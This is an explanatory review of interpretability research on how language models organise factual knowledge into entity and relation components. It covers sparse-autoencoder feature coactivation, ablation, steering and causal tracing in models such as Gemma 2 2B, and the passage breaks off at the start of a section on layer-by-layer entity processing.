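# How language models organise factual knowledge: entity and relation components, their depth, and their composition

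## What it means for factual knowledge to be modular

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and they learn many facts during that training. When Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, prompted Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B for the capital city of China, it assigned about 97% probability to "Beijing". The model computes that answer from about two billion learned numbers, none of which is labelled "China" or "capital". The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what these numbers do, and one of its older questions is how facts are organised among them.

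Researchers usually write a fact as a triple: an entity (China), a relation (capital city) and an object (Beijing). The names vary from paper to paper. The entity also goes by "subject", "head" or "concept", and the object by "attribute", "tail" or "target". A prompt such as "The capital city of China is" supplies the entity and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Several triples together make a grid:

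| | capital city | currency | language |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing | yuan | Chinese |
| Nigeria | Abuja | naira | English |

A network could store this grid cell by cell, as six unrelated facts. Or it could have one part for each row and one for each column, and combine a row part with a column part to answer each question. If it stored the facts cell by cell, damage to one part would remove one answer. If it used row and column parts, damage to the China part would remove a whole row of answers, and damage to the capital-city part would remove a whole column. Factual knowledge is modular, in the sense used here, if the network stores it in roughly this second way.

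No rule leads from "China" and "capital city" to "Beijing", so the network must store information specific to that cell, beyond the two row labels and three column labels. That information has to be in the entity part, the relation part, or whatever joins them, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about which.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. A common word is a single token, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes Piet, ro, Men and nea. Researchers mostly study the last token of such names because it is the first position where the model has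 access to the whole name.

At every position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts out as a fixed entry for the token, its embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied, 28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds two things to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. "Depth" means how far up the stack of layers something happens, so the residual stream contains more layers' additions at greater depth.

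The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it has access to and copies a weighted mix of their information to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. After the final layer, the network scores the vector at the last position against every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to make its prediction. So for the network to predict "Beijing" at the position of "is", some attention head must have moved information there from "China", directly or through another token.

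In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so word order affects what the vector at a token can contain. In "The capital city of China is", the vector at "China" can already reflect the request for a capital. In "China has the capital city", the relation comes after "China", so the information the network gathers at "China" can't depend on it.

### The tools

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. For example, researchers might collect the vectors at "is" from many prompts and fit a weighted sum of their entries for each relation, such as capital, currency or language. The probe predicts that a prompt asked for the relation with the highest sum. If it predicts correctly on new prompts, the vectors contain information about the relation in an accessible form. Popovič and Färber (2026) warn in *Tracing Relational Knowledge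 Recall in Large Language Models* that tracing a probe's decision back to its inputs explains the probe, not the computation inside the model.

To learn what the model uses, we have to intervene on it. *Ablation* means setting part of the network to zero and running the prompt again. If the probability of "Beijing" drops sharply when a neuron is zeroed, that neuron mattered for this prompt.

*Activation patching* takes a vector from one run and inserts it into another. To test a prompt about China's capital, for example, researchers run the model on "The capital city of Nigeria is", save the vector at "Nigeria" from some layer, and use it to replace the vector at "China" in the original run. If the model then answers "Abuja", the vector at that layer carried what the model needed about the country. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman,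 Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) keeps the two runs comparable by using a substitute entity of the same type, with the same number of tokens and the same position in the sentence.

*Causal tracing* (Meng et al., 2022) is a closely related method. It garbles the entity in the input so that the model no longer answers "Beijing", then restores the original internal vectors a few at a time. The information is located where restoring the vectors brings "Beijing" back.

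Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained network meant to address this. It represents a layer's vector as a few active entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those entries. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable idea, such as China. Deng and colleagues used dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer.

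*Steering* changes activations while the model runs to produce a chosen answer. When Deng and colleagues silence a group of China features and amplify a group of Nigeria features, the model answers "Abuja" to a question about China.

### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

The modern search for stored facts began with the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP has almost the same form as a lookup device. Leaving out constants, its output is

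FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of learned numbers, and f is a simple function that suppresses negative values. Each row of K is a key. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding row of V, the value, goes into the output.

They then checked what the keys respond to by sampling ten of the 4,096 keys in each of their model's 16 layers. For each sampled key, they retrieved the 25 training text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as fragments ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards they were mostly about meaning. For example, one key responded to text about television shows, and another to statements that something is part of something else. The last pattern looks a lot like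 a relation, although they were not looking for relations.

The values fit the lookup account less well. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the token that followed the key's top fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. So even the original lookup account involved a lot of mixing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still returned to the account and compared the memories with the newer dictionaries.

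In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts rather than text patterns. They gave BERT, an earlier kind of transformer that fills in blanks, queries such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each MLP neuron at the blank, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept only the neurons that had high totals for many different phrasings of the same fact. They called these the fact's "knowledge neurons" and found an average of 4.13 per fact.

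The figure of about four neurons per fact is partly a product of the procedure, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each relation until the average came out between two and five. Their experiments changing those neurons are more informative. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Changing neurons picked simply for being highly active had almost no effect. The selected neurons therefore do affect the model's answers, but a 29% drop does not mean the model has lost the fact.

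*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the claim that such neurons store knowledge ambitious. More relevant to the question of parts, Dai and colleagues found that two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they zeroed the stored values of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among facts about place of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) rose by 107% on those facts and by 1% on facts with other relations. These results hint at a column in the grid, a part shared by facts with the same relation. They provide little evidence about rows, because the comparison did not single out pairs of facts about the same entity.

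Neither study was designed to separate facts into components. A key responds to a whole stretch of text, and a knowledge neuron is associated with a whole triple. Researchers later asked whether the network produces "Beijing" by combining information about China with information about capitals.

### Three claims inside one hypothesis

Deng and colleagues give the clearest statement of the view that factual knowledge is modular, concluding that their results "suggest a modular organization of knowledge". That conclusion combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

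- *Separability.* The network has a part for China that serves questions about capital, currency and language alike, and a part for "capital city" that serves every country.
- *Order in depth.* These parts appear in a regular sequence, with entities present from the first layers and relations concentrated in later ones.
- *Predictable composition.* Exchange the China part for the Nigeria part and the answer becomes "Abuja". Exchange the relation part as well, from capital to language, and it becomes "English".

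A network could have perfectly separate parts spread over all depths, or parts in a strict order of depth that stop working when exchanged. Evidence for one of these properties (separateness, order by depth or exchangeability) is therefore only weak evidence for the others.

Separability comes in different strengths, and conflating them causes much confusion. The weakest is that a part is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read "China" or "capital city" from the activations. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Two parts can also be decodable from the same vector even when they are entangled in it.

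A part is *steerable* if changing it changes the answer in the expected direction. This is a stronger finding because it requires a causal connection. But a strong enough push towards Nigeria might override everything the network still holds about China, so successful steering does not show that the China part is gone, or that it was the only one.

In the strongest sense, knowledge is modular if each part is *detachable*, meaning that it can be removed without affecting the rest. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) sets out criteria that make this precise. A set of neurons and attention heads is *necessary* for a fact if setting their activations to zero lowers performance on that fact. It is *specific* if other facts survive the removal. It is *sufficient* if its activations, saved from a normal run, restore the answer in a prompt where placeholder characters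 have replaced the entity's name. For example, a part for China is necessary if the model fails on all facts about China without it, and specific if facts about Nigeria are unaffected.

Elhelo and colleagues found sets that meet their criteria, but each set supports one fact in one question format, which is smaller than a cell of the grid. For countries' official languages in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, removing a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. A test of detachability that uses only one question format could therefore easily mislead, because a model that no longer completes "The capital city of China is" may still pick Beijing from a list.

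### Three rival views

One rival view is that knowledge is *distributed and redundant*. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can answer. For most facts, they found that several layers were necessary, often with gaps between them, and that at least one other set of layers could do the same job. If recall works this way in general, a China part may well be decodable and even steerable, but it should be hard to detach, because removing one route leaves another. Ablation also becomes hard to interpret, since an answer that survives may have come through a normally inactive backup route. The fact should not appear at any single depth, and exchanging parts should work only where the exchange covers every route that matters. Otherwise, the remaining routes should still carry the old answer.

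Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, defend an *additive* view, in which many overlapping signals combine to produce the answer. Some signals favour things associated with the entity (for Germany, these include Berlin, the Rhine and BMW), others favour things that fit the relation (such as Berlin, London and Rome), and the correct answer scores highest because both kinds favour it. On this view, entity and relation signals are only partly separable, because some attention heads contribute both at once. The signals also need not arise in a strict order of depth, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Replacing the entity signal with another country's should usually produce the new country's answer, but a weak replacement should leave the old and new answers competing, with other facts about the entity and other capitals close behind.

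On the *selector* view, the entity part holds the attributes and the relation part only selects one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues had described recall as a process in which early layers load many attributes onto the entity's last token and attention then extracts the one that the relation calls for. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) turns a related idea into a mathematical model, in which the entity's vector is the sum of all its attributes and the relation picks one out. The two parts are separable, but the China vector contains Beijing, the yuan and Chinese, while the capital-city part contains no capitals. The attributes have to be in place before one is selected, so we should expect entities early and relations late, as on the modularity hypothesis. Exchanges should also work cleanly on both views. The views differ most on what happens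 when one removes the relation part. If the selector view is right, the model may stop answering "Beijing", but a probe should still be able to read Beijing from the vector at "China".

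## Finding country and relation components from features that fire together

When Gemma 2 2B processes a question about China's capital, many sparse-autoencoder features become active across its 26 layers. Some concern China, some concern capitals or geography, and others have no obvious connection to the question. Deng and colleagues link a feature in one layer to a feature in the next if both rise and fall on the same tokens of a prompt. They call a group of linked features a component and treat it as a candidate for the part of the network that handles China or the part that handles capital cities. An early version of their work covered only facts about countries, and the version in the 2026 ACL proceedings adds word translation and changes to verbs.

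### From a prompt to a graph of features

The features come from a public collection. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's encoder computes the feature activations f from the residual-stream vector x at one token, and its decoder computes the rebuilt vector x̂ from f:

f = S(W_enc · x + b_enc)

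x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The W's are matrices and the b's are vectors of learned numbers. The function S leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the residual stream, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimises

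‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Lieberum and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer. Feature 500 in layer 10 therefore has no built-in connection to feature 500 in layer 11, and anyone who wants to follow China through the network has to work out the connections afterwards. Deng and colleagues do so in five steps:

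1. They run a prompt through the model and record the activation of every feature at every token.
2. In each layer, they keep a feature only if it is among the five most active features on at least one token. A prompt of 30 tokens leaves at most 150 features per layer, and usually fewer, because the same feature can lead on several tokens.
3. For each pair of remaining features in adjacent layers, they compute the Pearson correlation between the two across the tokens of the prompt. If it exceeds 0.9, they draw an edge.
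4. They drop every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, using figures from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. They also drop features that have no edges left.
5. They split the remaining graph into connected components. Two features are in the same component if a path of edges leads from one to the other.

The Pearson correlation in step 3 is the covariance of two features divided by the product of their standard deviations:

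ρ(A, B) = cov(A, B) / (sd(A) · sd(B))

Suppose that on the eight-token prompt "So the capital city of China today is", feature A fires with strength 1 on "China" and nowhere else, and feature B in the next layer does the same. Their activations are identical, so their correlation is 1. Suppose feature C, also in the next layer, fires with strength 1 only on "capital". A and C each have a mean of 1/8 and a variance of 1/8 − 1/64 = 7/64. They never fire on the same token, so the average of their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 1/64 = −1/64. Their correlation is (−1/64) / (7/64) = −1/7, so the method draws no edge between them.

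The correlation depends on the pattern of firing across tokens, not its overall strength. If B fired ten times as strongly as A on every token, the correlation would still be 1. The threshold for an edge is strict. A feature that fires at full strength on "China" and half strength on "is" correlates with A at 0.88, which is just too low. Two features in the same component can correlate less than this, because they need only a path of edges between them. In principle, four edges with correlations just over 0.9 are enough to connect two features that don't correlate at all.

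### The tasks and the prompts

Deng and colleagues applied this procedure to three small grids. In the translation and verb tasks, the word takes the place of the entity.

| Task | Entities or words | Relations | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | China, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Russia, Spain, UK, US | capital city, currency, main language | 30 |
| Word translation | beautiful, cat, dog, fish, good, here, learn, love, red, run, you | Spanish, French, German | 33 |
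| Verb transformation | break, focus, hide, include, like, possess, sink, understand | synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form, first letter | 40 |

To extract components, they used few-shot prompts, which contain a few worked examples. The capital-city prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia in sentences like "The capital city of Peru is Lima", then ends with the unfinished sentence "The capital city of China is". For the ablation and steering experiments, they switched to a question without examples, "What is the capital city of China?", and an instruction to answer in at most two words. The change is useful because a component that mattered only in the original prompt would have little effect on the new one.

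Gemma 2 2B answers all 103 pairs correctly with both kinds of prompt, partly because of how Deng and colleagues chose the tasks. They also tried Spanish verb conjugation, facts about Nobel Prize winners and animal classification, but left these out of the main results because the model could not do them accurately. The findings therefore describe facts that the model recalls very reliably, and facts that it recalls less reliably might be represented differently.

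### Choosing the components that matter

Each country prompt yields about 70 components, most of which have little to do with the answer. To rank them, Deng and colleagues ablated each one and compared the model's predictions before and after. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the original probability of a token t and Q(t) its probability after the ablation, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

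where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if nothing changes, and it grows as the tokens that the model favoured lose probability. For a rough idea of the scale, treat everything other than "Beijing" as a single token and use natural logarithms. If an ablation lowers "Beijing" from 97% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it lowers "Beijing" to 5%, the divergence is about 2.8.

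Typically two or three of the 70 components had a much larger effect than the rest. For China, the top three for each relation always corresponded to the country or the relation in the prompt. The remaining components act as a rough control and show that removing an arbitrary group of features that fire together usually does not change the answer much. The control is imperfect because those groups were not matched to the important ones in size or activation strength.

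A high divergence does not show what a component is for. A component that stood for China would score highly, but so would one that the model needed to produce any sensible text. Deng and colleagues therefore looked at Neuronpedia's descriptions of the features, which GPT-4o mini had written by summarising the texts that activate each one. The descriptions within a component usually had a common theme, but none of the high-impact components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

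More generally, descriptions of this kind summarise when a feature fires but not what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features in Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, whose top contexts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering with these features switched the model's text to a collective "we" voice, so the label fitted the texts that activated the features better than it fitted their effect. Likewise, the tokens that become more or less likely after ablating a component called "China" are better evidence of what it does than the word cloud of its descriptions.

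The components are extracted automatically, but Deng and colleagues picked by hand the ones that would represent each country, word and relation, using rules of thumb that differed by task. For words and verbs, they often needed the union of several components. In the prompts for the verb "hide", for example, capitalisation appeared as three separate components and the past tense as two. They report that different choices gave the best performance on different tasks, which means that performance influenced the choice. They suggest replacing the manual step with a rule that ranks components by KL divergence and keeps what the top ones have in common across prompts, but they did not use this rule for the published results.

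### What the model answers without a component

Deng and colleagues removed either the country component or the relation component and recorded the five most likely next tokens. The leading ones for China and Nigeria were these, with probabilities in per cent:

| Question | Intact model | Without the country | Without the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, capital | Beijing 97 | Madrid 39, Warsaw 10 | the 12, China 6.7, Beijing 6.4 |
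| China, currency | Yuan 80, Ren 14 | Euro 64, Lira 20 | Yuan 59, Ren 14 |
| China, language | Mandarin 59, Chinese 37 | Spanish 49, English 22 | Chinese 24, China 18, Mandarin 11 |
| Nigeria, capital | Abuja 85, Lagos 11 | New 7.7, Islamabad 7.3 | Lagos 17, the 12, Nigeria 7.1 |
| Nigeria, currency | Naira 93 | Franc 16, Euro 9.1 | Naira 62, Dollar 6.0 |
| Nigeria, language | English 72, Ha 11 | English 50, French 31 | Nigeria 40, English 14 |

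("Ren" begins "renminbi", "Ha" begins "Hausa", and "New" presumably begins "New Delhi".)

Without its China component, the model still responds to questions about China's capital, currency or language with the right kind of answer, but for another country. Ablating a country component damages that country's row of the grid and leaves the relation columns working, as the modularity hypothesis predicts. Nigeria's language is the one weak case in the table. "English" remains the top answer at 50%, but it is a common answer to questions about languages, so this doesn't show that the model still had access to Nigeria.

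The relation ablations give more mixed results. Removing the capital-city component reduces the probability of "Beijing" to 6.4%, leaving it among other continuations loosely connected with China, including the country's name and "Shanghai" at 5%. This fits both the modularity hypothesis and the selector view. But without the currency component, the model still answers "Yuan" with 59% probability and "Naira" with 62%. The currency component therefore contributes to the answer, but most of the answer's probability doesn't depend on it. These ablations can't show whether the extracted component is incomplete or the model has another way of representing that the question is about money.

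The results for translation were clearer. The model normally translates "love" into Spanish as "Amor". Without the component for "love", it spreads its probability over quotation marks and Spanish articles such as "El" and "La", as if it were still translating into Spanish but had no word to translate. Without the component for Spanish, it gives the untranslated "Love" with 42% probability. In the verb task, removing the capitalisation component changes the top answer for "break" from "Break" to "break".

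Naming a component after the question in the prompt can easily overstate how much of the relation it covers. For example, when asked for the first letter of "break", the intact model answers "B". Without the first-letter component, its top answers are "K" and "E", which are other letters of the same word. A more exact name for the component might therefore be "first rather than any other letter", with some other part of the model supplying the general information that the answer should be a letter from the word.

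These results also show that a component need not push the model towards one fixed token. The China component supports "Beijing" in one question and "Yuan" in another, while its role stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes a similar point about single features, which can contribute coherently to a model's output without favouring the same tokens in every context.

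### How stable and how specific the components are

A component for China should be the same whichever question the prompt asks. Deng and colleagues found that the main China component from the capital-city prompt was identical to the one from the currency prompt, and that the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts were nearly identical. In Gemma 2 9B, a larger version of the model, the country components were again similar across relations, and the relation components were similar across countries.

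Some of this stability is expected, because in the first layers the vector at "China" is close to the word's embedding, which is the same in every prompt. But both prompts state the relation before they name the country, so in later layers attention could have brought the request for a capital or a currency into the vector at "China". If it did, the same features were still in the component.

The animal task that Deng and colleagues set aside suggests, however, that an entity component does not always stay the same across relations. They asked the model for the class, order and family of 26 animals. For species such as angelfish, the component grew as the question became more specific. The component from the class question was generally contained in the one from the order question, which was in turn contained in the one from the family question. The model did not know this material well,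 so the result deserves less weight than those for the country facts.

Because the country components were stable across prompts, Deng and colleagues defined the final China component as the intersection of the components from the capital, currency and language prompts. They defined the final capital-city component as the intersection of those from the ten countries. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what the prompts have in common, but it excludes by definition any feature specific to one country-relation pair, such as a feature that fires only for China's capital. The procedure would therefore return separate country and relation components even for a network that stored a good deal of its knowledge in pair-specific features. For China, little can have been lost between the capital and currency prompts, because those two components were already identical. For relations with less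 overlap across prompts, the discarded features might be the interesting ones.

To test specificity, Deng and colleagues removed components from one task and measured the model's accuracy on all three. When testing on the same task, they left out questions that overlapped with the removed components.

| Components removed from | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
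|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The top row is strong evidence that the model has separate components for different countries and relations. When the components for one country and one relation are removed, the model still correctly answers questions about other countries and relations. Deng and colleagues suggest that translation gets slightly worse because information about countries and information about languages overlap.

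However, comparing probabilities could reveal side effects that the accuracy scores in this table miss. An answer generally counts as correct if one of the accepted words appears within five generated tokens, so an ablation that lowered the probability of another country's answer from 97% to 60% would leave the score at 100%. The test also uses only two question formats, both of which ask the model to produce the answer itself, so it doesn't cover the range of formats that made such a difference for Elhelo and colleagues.

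The method largely fails in the bottom row. Removing the components for verb transformations cuts accuracy to between 63% and 73% on every task, even questions about currencies and capitals, so these components evidently contain something the model needs more generally. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar problem with a group of three features. The model could do without any one of them, but suppressing all three made it produce placeholder text even on unrelated tasks. Ablating a large group can therefore cause damage that ablating its members individually would not predict. When this happens, a large KL divergence is weak evidence about the relation in question.

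The density filter may have contributed to the trouble with verbs. It removes features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, and past-tense verbs probably make up more than 1% of ordinary English text. The filter would remove a feature that responded to all of them, so a past-tense component would have to be built from narrower features. Mentions of capital cities are rare enough to avoid this problem. Deng and colleagues warn that they examined only sparse features. In preliminary experiments, ablating the dense features made the output incoherent, so these features do something important, but nobody knows how much the model relies on them to answer a question about China.

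### Grouping by position or by meaning

Deng and colleagues' method groups features by the tokens on which they fire, regardless of what the features represent, so some of the separation between country and relation may come from the layout of the prompt. This is an inference from the procedure, and Deng and colleagues do not report it. In the few-shot prompt about China's capital, "China" occurs once, near the end, while "capital" and "city" occur four times each at regular intervals. A feature that fires only on "China" therefore cannot correlate above 0.9 with a feature that fires on every "capital", however the network uses the two later on.

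The same rule can join features that should be separate. Suppose that at the final "is" the model activates a feature for China in one layer and a feature for capital cities in the next, and that neither fires anywhere else. Their correlation would be 1, so they would end up in the same component even though one represents the country and the other the relation. The worked examples in the prompt make this less likely, because a feature for "the question asks for this country's capital" would probably fire at Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as well as at China, which would distinguish it from features specific to China.

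Varying the prompt's layout could test how much it affects the grouping. A prompt might ask for the capital, currency and language of China in turn, so that the country's name recurs and each relation appears once. If the same features still grouped together, the grouping would depend less on word position.

The ablations partly address this worry, because the layout of a prompt may determine which features end up in a group but not what the model outputs once the group is removed. Removing the China component produces Madrid for the capital, the euro for the currency and Spanish for the language. There would be no reason to expect this if the component were merely a collection of features that happened to fire on the same token. The effect also appears with the bare question, in which the country and the relation occur once each. Deng and colleagues' steering experiments provide stronger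 evidence, since amplifying another country's component usually produces that country's answer.

However, the country ablations may not show that the China component contains what the model knows about China, such as its link to Beijing. Most of the country components begin in the first layer, so removing the China features from that point onwards may amount to deleting the word "China" from the question before the model has looked anything up. A model that has to complete "The capital city of [blank] is" can only guess at a capital, and Madrid is a reasonable guess. On this interpretation, the ablations show only that the model keeps the identity of the country separate from the request for a capital. The link to Beijing could be in the weights of later layers, which read the country's identity and add its attributes. One way to test this is to compare the ablated model's guesses with those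 of an intact model that reads a prompt with the country's name blanked out. A close match would suggest that the China component identifies the country rather than storing facts about it.

### Sparse autoencoders as evidence

These results depend on SAEs, which never reconstruct a model's activations exactly. When Deng and colleagues intervene, the model runs on the decoder's output instead of its own activations. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction raises the model's prediction error more than replacing the output of an MLP or of attention. They attribute this to the residual stream being the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, so a small error in it affects everything downstream.

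The effect of reconstruction error is harder to assess when an intervention covers many layers. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, with SAE reconstructions. With ordinary SAEs, prediction error rose much less than the sum of the rises from replacing each layer on its own. Testing each layer separately therefore can't provide an estimate of the side effects of an intervention on 20 layers. Reconstruction error is unlikely to explain the main results on countries, since random inaccuracy would not replace Beijing with other capitals and the yuan with other currencies. But it could well account for part of the KL divergence, particularly for components that span many layers.

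Poduval and colleagues also help to explain why the components span so many layers. In both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, a linear map from an earlier layer predicts a large share of the activations at a later one, because the residual stream carries most of its contents forward. Separate SAEs then describe the same information again at each layer. A chain of twenty China features may therefore be one signal captured separately by twenty SAEs, rather than twenty steps of processing. Poduval and colleagues' remedy is to train each later SAE only on what the linear map fails to predict. Applying the coactivation method to such SAEs would show where the network adds new information about China.

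Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features at each layer to predict the features at the next, so the links between layers form during training instead of being recovered from correlations afterwards. In eight language models, these features corresponded more closely between adjacent layers than comparable sparse features did. Kaneko and colleagues also compare interventions that shift the model's output distribution by the same amount, to separate the effect of steering from the effect of reconstruction. Deng and colleagues' ablations would benefit from a similar comparison.

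The dictionaries also miss some information. Deng and colleagues tried their method on transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They looked for components for French, German and Spanish, and found ones that affected the output for only seven of the eleven words. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all of the most active features without changing the answer. They attributed this partly to information in the error term, the part of the activations that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Steering with the components they found worked about 27% of the time, much less often than with SAEs.

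That contrast makes sense because the two tools intervene in different places. An SAE on the residual stream acts on everything accumulated there, whichever layer or attention head wrote it, while a transcoder acts only on what one MLP adds. Blocking the China component in the residual stream at successive layers shows that the answer depends on information about China passing through, but not which parts of the network wrote that information or which weights hold it.

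The most basic doubt is whether SAE features are the units the model itself uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. On real language-model activations, the paper compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. So an SAE can produce readable features and successful edits without finding the units the model uses.

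*Steering LLMs?* (2026) is more favourable to SAEs, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines for steering. It treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. It warns that the encoder may respond to more than the signal of interest, and so considers the decoder's directions the more natural representation of a feature. This matters for coactivation because Deng and colleagues group features by the encoder's responses, while the effect of an ablation depends on the decoder's directions. If the encoder responds to something incidental about the token "China", the feature may join the China component without contributing anything to it.

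This weakens the inference that the network itself represents China with these features because removing them stops the model from answering "Beijing". The ablation results themselves still stand. Someone could test the inference by repeating the coactivation procedure with one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries. If country and relation components with similar effects appeared there too, the separation would be a broad property of the model's activations, and it would matter little which particular features are in the China component.

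## How a model builds up what it knows about an entity

Deng and colleagues' ablations may remove only a country's name, not what the model knows about it. Researchers have tracked the vectors at an entity's tokens from layer to layer to find out what the layers add to the name.

### From a name to its attributes

A name such as "Angela Merkel" usually spans several tokens, which attention has to combine before the model can treat them as one person. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that in GPT-J, attention in the earliest layers at the last token of the name strongly affected the answer, probably because the model was recognising the name as a unit. The same measurement in GPT-2 XL showed no such effect.

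The early evidence about what happens next came from causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", adding random noise to the entity's embeddings. They measured two quantities:

total effect = P(Seattle, normal run) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

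Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the entity's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect of restoring only the MLP outputs at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues then froze the MLPs at the entity's last token in their noisy state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as before. We would expect this if the middle MLPs add the facts, because a clean vector from a low layer has yet to pass through them, but one from a higher layer already has. Freezing attention produced no such difference.

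Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs recall an entity's properties, and conjectured that any one of these layers could store a given fact equally well. Tracing can't easily test that conjecture, because it usually restores several adjacent layers at once. In one example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), it restores ten. The paper also shows that the layers tracing picks out are often not the best ones to edit.

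To see what an entity's vector contains, Geva and colleagues scored the vector at the entity's last token against the whole vocabulary at each layer of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which the models normally do only after the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. The share of the top 50 words that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, which they called the "attributes rate", rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. In GPT-2, the best of an entity's token embeddings averaged only 19%, so most of these associations come from later processing. Cancelling the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs cut the rate by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs instead cut it by less than 30%.

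Later papers call this step subject enrichment. According to Geva and colleagues, information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt before attention extracts the answer. When they replaced the enriched entity vectors used by attention with vectors from early layers, extraction fell by up to half.

The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge, however. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok, so the vector seems to hold associations as well as facts. When attention extracted the right answer, that answer had ranked, on average, only about 1,000th of the 50,000 vocabulary words in the entity's own vector.

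The roles of MLPs and attention in recalling facts may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but found that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen-based models.

### Finding the layers that one fact needs

These experiments averaged over many facts or disabled many layers at once, so they can't show how much processing a particular fact requires. Hochman and colleagues measured this with two operations on the entity's vectors.

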